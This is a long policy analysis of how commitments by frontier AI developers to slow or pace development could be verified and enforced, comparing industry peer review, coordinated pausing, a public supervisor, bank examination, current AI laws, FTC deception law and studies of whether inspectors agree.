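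In November ten AI companies and six governments also signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, shut down systems that go wrong and follow common technical standards. These are joint guardrails of a sort, but they cover how companies handle risks, not how fast they develop AI. Google and Meta had not signed, and BetaKit noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

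CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Each company will also aim to have a committee of its own board review its compliance by 31 January, but no company will review its peers.

### Would it work among frontier developers?

The nuclear and chemical industries differed in several ways, so two cases cannot show which mattered most. On the five differences that seem most relevant, AI developers look either similar to the chemical companies or worse placed than they were.

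| Condition | Nuclear operators, 1980s | Chemical companies before 2005 | American frontier developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | By law and through a mutual insurer | Mainly reputation | Mainly reputation |
| Product rivalry | Very little | Considerable | Intense |
| Number of members | More than 50 | More than 150 | About five |
| Feared regulator | Could close a plant | Could fine, but most reported emissions were legal | No federal agency with power over pace |
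| Power to exclude | Strong, because of insurance | Weak | None yet |

#### Shared liability

Nuclear operators have a financial stake in the safety of each other's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute. The limit on their contributions was $5 million per reactor until 1988, when Congress raised it to $63 million. The operators also own the mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants.

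A catastrophe would hurt every AI developer, but a smaller scandal may well help the competitors of the company responsible. In November California sued OpenAI over its safeguards, citing the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic went public within days, and its shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. A first-day rise has many causes, but investors evidently did not think OpenAI's troubles had ruined its main rival. Developers could create shared liability by contract, for example by insuring one another against the damage their models cause.

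#### Product rivalry

In the 1980s most nuclear operators were regional monopolies that sold electricity at regulated prices, so lending an engineer to inspect another company's plant gave away nothing of commercial value. A Google engineer inside Anthropic could learn how to build a better model, and Anthropic already withholds its model architecture even from METR, which has no product to sell. An industry body for AI would therefore need permanent staff who could not return quickly to a developer, and their knowledge would soon be out of date.

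Rivalry also distorts the verdict. OpenAI would gain if reviewers held Anthropic back, so Anthropic would have reason to distrust any OpenAI employee on the review team. Alternatively, the companies could treat one another leniently by agreeing on a generous definition of "adequate", which would be worse for everyone else because that definition would carry the authority of the whole industry.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The example is fair evidence about competitive pressure, but it has little bearing on peer review because Airbus had no role in checking Boeing's aircraft.

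Some evidence suggests that peer review can survive competition. INPO continued its work after many American reactors began selling power in competitive wholesale markets from the late 1990s. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman found that safety did not deteriorate at plants that moved from regulated utilities to independent owners, and that some measures improved. But electricity is the same whoever generates it, so an operator cannot win customers by copying another's product.

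Competition can even make companies want a common body. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI called for industry standards so that companies that take longer over testing and security do not lose out to faster competitors. Avoiding that disadvantage is a good reason to join, but not to comply once rivals have slowed down.

#### Number of members

A group of only five AI developers has advantages, since their chief executives can meet in one room and none of them can go unnoticed. But every reviewer from another member would work for a major competitor, whereas INPO could assemble a panel of outside executives to advise on Peach Bottom without choosing anyone who competed with Philadelphia Electric. Expelling one developer would also leave a fifth of the group racing without any review, which the other four might be unable to tolerate.

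#### A feared regulator

No federal agency can order an AI developer to stop training on the grounds that its managers have grown complacent. California's lawsuit shows that a state can put legal pressure on a company, but a court case about past conduct works much more slowly than an order to shut down a reactor. The prospect of new law is a more immediate source of pressure. do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, reports that Democratic gains in the midterm elections could revive efforts to establish AI safety rules, though President Trump has opposed broad restrictions.

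Fear of future legislation may lead companies to set up an industry body, but Responsible Care suggests that this fear may not be enough to make the body work, because companies can satisfy legislators for a while just by joining.

#### Power to exclude

The NRC requires operators to insure their plants against accidents, and the insurer took an interest in INPO's evaluations, so an operator that fell out with INPO risked more than embarrassment. A developer that SAFA excluded would lose a seal of approval but could go on selling its models. Insurers, cloud companies or government buyers could make exclusion more serious by dealing only with members in good standing. This would give SAFA real power, including the power to keep out new competitors, which some developers of open models already fear.

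### Coordinated pausing

Peer review tells companies about one another's conduct but leaves open what they should do with a bad result. An early proposal made the response collective. In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, suggested a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons.
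2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses the development and release of similar models, restricts access to those already in use and holds back related research.
3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who also pause work on similar models.
4. The developer secures and studies the model, and puts adequate safety precautions in place.
5. The companies resume work once they have met certain safety thresholds.

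The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or the law. Alaga and Schuett named the Frontier Model Forum as one body that could pass on the warnings, and one of several that could be given powers to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. They also considered having developers scrutinise one another, but noted that a recent survey had found little support for this. Their main practical concern was that competition law might forbid the scheme.

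A collective pause is attractive because a developer that reports a dangerous result does not fall behind. If the scheme had covered OpenAI's pause in September, rivals would also have had to stop similar work, giving OpenAI less reason to delay the pause or cut it short. A collective pause also discourages false accusations, because the accuser would have to pause too.

But the same burden gives every member a reason to hope that nobody finds a problem, and a body that the members control may come to investigate less thoroughly. A company that has fallen behind might instead hope that a problem is found. If its next model was months from being ready, a general pause would delay the leaders and do it little harm.

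Alaga and Schuett left it to further research to define how dangerous a capability must be and which models count as "similar". They wanted the threshold to be high enough that pauses were rare, but low enough to avoid missing any dangerous model. It is hard for fallible reviewers to meet both aims. If every false alarm in the earlier five-developer example stopped all five companies, they would pause needlessly about every seven or eight months.

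The scheme also does nothing to limit pace until a model fails. Companies could race towards the threshold at any speed, and the first to reach it would not fall behind the others by stopping there. Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits shares this feature, but his limits would be published in advance and based partly on a number, so developers could see how close they were and slow down before building the model everyone was worried about.

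## The case for a public supervisor

Any scheme that developers run among themselves, including a collective pause, binds only those that join. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public, however safely the others operate. A law would cover Anthropic and Meta equally, although of the two only Anthropic had signed the Paris call.

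A public supervisor could also compel evidence. METR had to negotiate for what it saw at Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies held some things back. A government examiner can demand documents, and lying to a federal examiner is a crime. The autumn's promises also lack an adjudicator. A supervisor would fill that role and have final authority over what "adequate" means. People would still disagree with its verdicts, but the same verdicts would apply to every company.

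The two-company example shows what a legal penalty adds. There, each company complied only because it valued future cooperation. Suppose instead that a supervisor examines each company separately, with a false-alarm rate a and a detection rate b, and imposes a penalty F after an adverse finding. Racing earns a company an extra 2 and raises its chance of a penalty from a to b, so it complies if

F ≥ 2 / (b − a).

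With fairly good reviewing (10% and 60%), F must be at least 4, and false alarms reduce a compliant company's average payoff by 0.4 a quarter. With poor reviewing (25% and 50%), F must be at least 8, and false alarms reduce that payoff by 2 a quarter, leaving the company with 1, the same as if both companies raced. The law can therefore replace trust between rivals, but only if the examiners are competent.

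A company that expects to win a decisive lead may not fear any fine, so many supporters want the supervisor to be able to stop a model as well as punish its developer.

### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay Amodei proposed that American legislation should contain at least five elements:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. It would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators.
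2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them. They could be officials or licensed private reviewers.
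4. **A speed limit.** This is the legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds, with safety and security requirements for each, and block models that passed a threshold without meeting them.

HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed summary, notes that the fifth power would extend to models that pose no imminent risk. It also reports that Amodei named the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a suitable agency.

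These proposals go well beyond Amodei's position in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its model and called for the government to have the power to block the deployment of dangerous models. Blocking deployment does little for pacing, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The November version covers training and internal use, where most of the race takes place.

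Deciding what counts as an "unacceptable risk" still requires judgement. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". According to thezvi, he also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies that comply with it to still be open to lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness.

Anthropic's lobbyists had circulated a weaker draft bill in September. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who explained that the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment. Leaving the final decision to a judge protects companies from a vindictive official, but a judge with no background in AI might take months to decide whether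 safeguards were sufficient. Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language.

### Captured, slow or too powerful

Critics fear that the supervisor would come to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. HotAir argues that hardly anyone outside the frontier companies has the expertise to judge them, and that the likely evaluators have close ties to Anthropic. It offers no support for its more personal allegations, but independent experts are scarce. HotAir also relays a complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation would cover any model trained with 10^25 FLOP, about 1% of what the largest models now use. Under Anthropic's June framework, coverage also depended on revenue or research spending, which should exempt most small firms.

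David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, expects a public supervisor to cause delays. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling one proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences. He pointed out that the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration take years to approve new products. Amodei conceded in June that regulators often lack the information they need, and that AI can change completely before Congress acts.

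Delay is a weaker objection to a pacing law than to most laws, since slowing companies down is part of the purpose. Unequal delay is more worrying, because a company that waits two weeks for a decision gains a lead over its closest rival if that rival waits twelve. Fixed deadlines would help, but the law would also have to specify what happens when the supervisor misses one. If training can then go ahead, an understaffed supervisor will end up approving models it has not examined, but if training stays blocked, the supervisor can stop a company by failing to decide.

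Others think a supervisor would have too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

However, officials already have some of this power without a dedicated law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency that enforces published rules. Such an agency could still abuse its power, but a company would at least know which rule it was accused of breaking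 and could appeal.

No American supervisor could bind Chinese developers, which HotAir considers a decisive objection. Amodei would answer with export controls on chips and better protection of model weights, to preserve the American lead while companies slow down. That would limit how much pacing the law could demand, because slowing American companies by more than their lead would forfeit it. On the other side, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. They consider a slowdown inadequate however well the government enforces it.

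### How bank examiners enforce a judgement

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks the comparison is too favourable to them, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. She points out that government examiners work permanently inside large banks, with access to systems and staff. They can tell a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. Amodei's voluntary evaluators can only investigate and report. If a company chose its own evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions, Hill would regard them as something like an internal compliance department.

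American examiners rate banks using a system called CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component, and the bank overall, from 1 (best) to 5. The overall score is not an average, and examiners can give management extra weight.

The management score is the closest equivalent to a judgement about a developer's safeguards. Examiners ask whether directors and managers can identify, measure and control the bank's risks, and a profitable bank can still score badly. A bank generally needs a score of 1 or 2, both overall and for management, to count as "well managed". If it falls short, its parent company may lose the freedom to expand into new businesses.

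When examiners find a weakness, they send the bank's board a confidential finding and usually set a deadline for fixing it. If the bank does not fix it, the examiners can negotiate an informal agreement, which also stays confidential. The next step is a formal order, which is normally public and which the agency can back with fines or the removal of managers. The legal test for many orders is whether the bank engaged in an "unsafe or unsound" practice. This standard is as qualitative as "adequate safeguards", but the regulator applies it, and the bank can contest the order before an administrative judge and then in a federal court.

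The Federal Reserve (the Fed) has used this system to pace a company. In February 2018, after a series of scandals over the treatment of customers, it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had improved its governance and controls. The cap was a fixed amount, about $1.95 trillion of assets, but the Fed had to judge whether the bank had improved enough to lift it. It did so in June 2025, more than seven years later. Wells Fargo had a strong incentive to consider itself ready sooner, but the Fed made the decision. A regulator could apply the same combination to AI by fixing a limit on training and judging for itself when the developer's safeguards justified raising it.

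Confidential ratings suit banks, because publishing a bad one could cause a run. They would suit AI developers less well, because each developer wants to know whether its rivals are complying. Developers might be satisfied knowing that a supervisor with power over all of them had checked, but they would have to trust the supervisor to act on what it found.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed in March 2023 even though its examiners had known about many of its problems. That April, the Fed published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, that criticized the Fed's own supervision of the bank.

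The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Late in 2021 examiners issued six findings about how it managed liquidity. In May 2022 they issued three more, on board oversight, risk management and internal audit. That summer they lowered the management score to 3 and classed the parent company's governance and controls as deficient, which restricted its expansion. In November they issued a finding on interest-rate risk. They began drafting an informal enforcement agreement but had not completed it when depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023. Regulators closed the bank the next day. It then had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

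According to the review, the bank's own model showed in 2022 that the bank had exceeded its internal limit on interest-rate risk. Managers then changed the model's assumptions about deposits, which lowered the reported risk but not the actual risk. A developer faces a very similar temptation to redefine "adequate".

The review concluded that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did identify. Staff said a change of policy in the preceding years had put them under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. The law had not stopped them from acting sooner.

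A single failure shows that resident staff, access and legal powers may not be enough, but it cannot show how often supervision works, because the public rarely hears about banks that fixed their problems. AI examiners would face similar pressure to wait for more evidence, probably with less time to collect it.

The Fed has since made one of its ratings more lenient. Large bank holding companies receive separate scores for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Under a rule the Fed adopted in November 2025, a company can keep its "well managed" status with one score in the milder of two deficient grades. Previously, it lost that status if any score was deficient. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had only one such score in 2022, for governance and controls, although the bank's own management score would still have counted against it. Judgements about governance therefore matter less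 than they did, at least for companies with adequate capital and liquidity.

### Adherence and adequacy in current law

Existing AI laws give officials much less power than bank examiners have. Most of these laws test whether a company follows its own safety framework (adherence), but few test whether the framework is good enough (adequacy).

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. They must publish any material change to it, with their reasons, within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They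 must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 specifies the subjects a framework must cover, but not how strict the framework must be. A developer with lenient thresholds complies if it describes them clearly and keeps to them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act follows the Californian approach but requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's 2025 version also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been a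 true test of adequacy, but the governor's amendments removed that prohibition.

Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit. An outside auditor is more likely than a company's own staff to notice that the company has ignored its framework, but a compliance audit does not assess whether a better framework would have delayed the model. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, provided for private bodies to certify developers' safety practices and for certified developers to receive some protection in court. Certification would come closer to assessing whether those practices are adequate, though a private body would make the assessment. California's AB 1405 provided for AI auditors to enrol with the state and for the public to be able to report misconduct.

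The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a regulator can find a developer's safeguards insufficient even if the developer followed its own framework perfectly. The accompanying Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, offers one way to comply. Signatories must periodically assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they are following it, and report to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model.

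| Law | Does it test adherence? | Does it test adequacy? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, through the attorney general | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | No, after the governor's amendments |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, through an annual independent audit | Not directly |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, with the Commission as judge |

None of these laws limits the pace of AI development. The European duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that an American company uses only to build its successor.

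Testing whether a developer follows its own framework could still help with pacing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. If Anthropic added the 14-day wait to its SB 53 framework, a breach would violate California law. The maximum penalty is tiny compared with the value of a lead, but the attorney general could demand the records. Adding the promise to extend the January delay unless "satisfied" would help less, because the state would have to prove what managers thought.

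### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not yet passed an equivalent law. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with several colleagues on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

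Much of the argument is about state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on an earlier draft that would have overridden state rules for three years. The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text had not appeared. Its companion article, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", another judgement with no obvious decision-maker.

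The current Congress ends on 3 January, and bills it has not passed will lapse. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A law with strong powers over the pace of AI development would therefore need his consent or many Republican votes.

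### When a broken promise is deceptive

Federal law already covers some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

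The 14-day wait would make a fairly simple case. If Anthropic told customers that it was observing the wait while its capabilities teams were using the new model on day five, the statement would be false. Amodei claims in his own essay that responsible practices sometimes attract customers, which would help the FTC show that the promise was material if Anthropic argued that waiting periods don't affect which chatbot people choose.

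A company's claim to be "satisfied" with its safeguards is harder to challenge because it is an opinion. The FTC would need evidence that managers did not hold that opinion or had no reasonable basis for it. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court took a similar approach to statements made to investors, holding that a sincere opinion in a share-offering document can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. If Anthropic said in such a document that its safeguards were adequate when nobody had reviewed them, it could be liable even if its executives believed the statement.

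Deception law has limited value for holding AI developers to pacing commitments. A company can usually avoid liability by announcing a change of policy before acting on the change. A first offence normally leads to an order, with large fines only if the company breaks the order. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating the settlement. An AI developer could train many generations of models in the seven years between the settlement and the penalty.

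On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. It is not an accusation and may end without charges. But the FTC can demand internal documents, so it could obtain evidence about safety decisions that the companies would never show a rival.

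### One framework for the law, another for the company

If the law can penalise a company for breaking its published framework, the company's lawyers will want that framework to promise as little as possible.

Anthropic's critics say this has already happened with the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports Nathan Calvin's charge that Anthropic was the first developer to write a weaker second document of this kind. Calvin also says the document has no binding provisions on the internal use of models, which is the use that matters most for pacing.

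A company may have an innocent reason to keep ambitious commitments out of the legal document. It may want to experiment with them without risking a penalty each time it has to revise one, and it might drop them if it had to include everything. But keeping them separate means the public could give Anthropic credit for a policy that California cannot enforce as a framework.

The law partly covers the second document. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, and federal deception law applies to any public promise. A regulator could extend this coverage by requiring developers to file every safety policy they publish and explain any differences between them. An embedded evaluator could then ask staff which document they were using when they made the decision.

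## Do different reviewers reach the same verdict?

An embedded evaluator, a panel of rivals or a federal examiner might each have to decide whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate. The verdict is useful only if another competent reviewer with the same evidence would probably have reached it too. Otherwise, a company that receives an adverse finding can blame the choice of reviewer, and its rivals cannot easily tell whether the complaint is justified.

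Researchers call agreement among reviewers "reliability". It differs from validity, which is whether the verdict is correct. Reviewers can all reach the same wrong verdict, just as a ruler that is an inch too long gives the same wrong length every time.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers separately read the same 200 case files. Each finds compliance in 180 and a breach in 20.

| | Second reviewer finds compliance | Second reviewer finds a breach |
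|---|---|---|
| First reviewer finds compliance | 165 | 15 |
| First reviewer finds a breach | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 170 files, or 85%, which sounds impressive. But because each clears 90% of the files, they would often agree even if they decided at random. Both would find compliance in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of files and a breach in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this:

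kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The figure here is so low because the two reviewers seldom found breaches in the same files. The table shows that at least one reviewer found a breach in 35 files, but both did in only five (14%). Rivals would act on adverse findings, so that overlap should matter more to them than the 85% overall agreement.

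Kappa also depends on how common breaches are. The "fairly good" reviewers in the earlier two-company example caught 60% of breaches and raised false alarms in 10% of compliant quarters. If breaches occur in 10% of quarters and the reviewers make mistakes independently, two of them will agree 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.18. If breaches occur in half of quarters, they will agree only 67% of the time, but their kappa will rise to 0.27. Anyone who publishes an agreement figure should therefore also publish the full table of verdicts.

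### Australian nursing homes

The best evidence that reviewers can agree about vague standards comes from nursing homes. In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 nursing home standards, which required, for example, that staff respect residents' dignity and that homes have a "homelike environment". *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) reported that inspectors applied these standards more consistently than the researchers had expected.

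Their study covered 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A government team of two or three inspectors visited each home as usual, and an experienced nurse inspected it independently at the same time. The nurse and the team were not allowed to discuss the standards during the visit. Each side rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". They then compared ratings and discussed their differences, and either side could change its ratings.

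The two sides gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes before any discussion and in 94% afterwards. The reliability coefficient for the total score across all 31 standards, where 1 is perfect consistency, was 0.93 before discussion and 0.96 after it. Differences in the information they had collected caused about as many disagreements as differences in how they interpreted the standards.

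American inspectors had far more precise rules, and far more of them. There were over 500 federal standards by 1986, and most inspectors also had to check state rules, which took the total above a thousand. Three studies sent two teams to the same homes and compared the deficiencies they reported:

| Place | Homes | Gap between visits | Overlap between the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | 8% of all deficiencies |
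| Tennessee | 21 | One day | 25% of the rules cited by the first team |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% of all deficiencies |

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also observed 103 inspections in the two countries, and thought they could explain the difference. American teams could not properly check a thousand rules, so inspectors formed a general impression of what was wrong, searched for a rule to cite, and marked most of the others as met without discussing them. One team found the food so bad that a proper investigation would have taken more time than it had, so it rated every dietary standard as met and asked a dietician to come back two weeks later. Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards, listing the good and bad points under each, and had to explain every rating to the home's managers.

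Australian inspectors also focused on outcomes for residents. Two inspectors may never agree on what good food is, but they can ask the residents and agree on whether most of them like it. In Chicago, by contrast, an inspector ignored a rule against a man and a woman in adjoining rooms sharing a toilet, because neither resident could use the toilet and moving them would have caused distress. He warned the managers that another inspector might cite them for it.

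American restaurant inspections fit this explanation. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) found that pairs of inspectors in the Seattle area disagreed 60% of the time after seeing identical conditions. They were applying a complicated health code, and the federal model for such codes is nearly 800 pages long.

### How far the nursing-home result goes

The comparison between the countries is weaker than it looks, because the Australian study measured agreement on every rating, while the American ones measured overlap between adverse findings. In the 200-file example, those two measures gave 85% and 14% for the same pair of reviewers. Braithwaite and Braithwaite answered part of this objection well. Fewer than half the homes met 12 of the 31 standards, and the two sides agreed about as often on adverse ratings as on favourable ones. But they accepted that more rules create more ways for inspectors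 who notice the same things to classify the same problem differently.

The fairest American comparison with Australia is probably the New York and Massachusetts study, because both teams there also visited at the same time. Its 58% overlap is much higher than the 8% in Wisconsin. All the samples were small, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite conceded that their claim about the two countries "may simply not be true".

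Australian inspectors may also have agreed partly because they did not look very hard. To check whether residents controlled their own money, they asked the responsible manager to explain the system, looked at the paperwork and talked to residents and visitors. A team that did a full audit might have found fraud and so disagreed with a team that did not. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem the initial Australian visits missed. Two reviewers who read an AI company's safety policy and interviewed its author would probably agree that all was well, but a third who spent three weeks attacking the safeguards might not.

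The agreement also depended on more than the wording of the standards. Governments, nursing homes, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards together, and 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on them. The study did not test whether inspectors in different states applied the standards consistently, but its fieldwork suggested serious problems. Auditors of AI developers could easily have the same trouble, because each signatory of the White House Accord may choose its own auditor and method. If Anthropic's auditor is stricter than OpenAI's, Anthropic could receive an adverse finding for safeguards that would have passed at OpenAI.

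Pacing promises also have no equivalent of the residents. The disasters that the safeguards are meant to prevent have not happened, so there are no victims to ask whether the safeguards were adequate. Reviewers can test whether a monitoring system catches a simulated attack, which is a kind of outcome, but they would still have to decide how many attacks it may miss.

### The American nuclear regulator's plant ratings

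Broad standards worked less well for the NRC. In 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, it introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), partly to make its regional offices more consistent. Every 18 to 24 months, its staff graded each plant in four to seven broad areas. By the 1990s the grades were superior, good and acceptable.

Lochbaum (2014) argued in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* that the areas were so broad and the periods so long that assessors could easily find a few examples to support what they already believed. According to Wellock, the NRC's historian, the consultancy Towers Perrin criticised the assessments as subjective in a 1994 report. Plant operators had an interest in weakening an unwelcome grading system, but the NRC came to share the criticism. In 1997 the commissioners asked for objective standards (Callan, 1997, in *Integrated Review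 of the NRC Assessment Process for Operating Commercial Nuclear Reactors*). The agency suspended SALP in September 1998. Six months later its senior official told the commissioners that oversight was "frequently subjective" and the resulting action sometimes "neither scrutable nor predictable" (Travers, 1999, in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*).

The complaint was plausible, although hard evidence was scarce. Braithwaite and Braithwaite knew of hardly any studies of inspectors' reliability outside nursing homes. Ho reports that individual nuclear inspectors detected anywhere from under 10% to over 60% of violations, which suggests some of the inconsistency began before anyone assigned a grade.

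### What replaced the ratings

The NRC began using its replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, across the industry in spring 2000. Operators report performance indicators every quarter, and inspectors look at what the indicators do not cover. The NRC grades both by colour, and a given colour is supposed to mean the same level of concern whichever source it comes from. For example:

| Colour | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage from an inspection finding |
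|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | More than 3 | Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | More than 6 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 25 | More than 1 in 10,000 |

A published table called the action matrix then sets out how the NRC should respond. If all of a plant's results are green, it receives only the basic inspections. One white result brings an extra inspection, and more serious results bring wider inspections and involve more senior officials.

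People still have to make many judgements. An inspector has to notice a problem and decide whether it is more than minor, and an analyst then has to estimate how much danger it added. Suppose a broken pump would raise the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000 if it stayed broken all year. Being broken for 30 days would add about 0.8 in a million, which is rated green, while 60 days would add about 1.6 in a million, which is rated white. Two honest analysts could therefore choose different colours because they disagree about when the pump failed. But they would know exactly what they disagreed about and could look for evidence to settle it, which was much harder for assessors who disagreed about whether a plant was "good" or "superior".

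Some areas, such as emergency planning, do not fit this calculation well, and the NRC promised risk-based thresholds only "where feasible". During the design, people also asked how the system would treat a plant with many small problems that never crossed a threshold. The worry was reasonable, and the indicators later gave no warning of the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

The new process does distinguish between plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a campaign group that often criticises the NRC, counted 20 reactors that had spent considerable time outside the best category in the process's first decade. Lochbaum, who wrote for the same group, called the process "less imperfect" than SALP. Neither the count nor the comparison shows whether two inspectors would now give the same plant the same colours.

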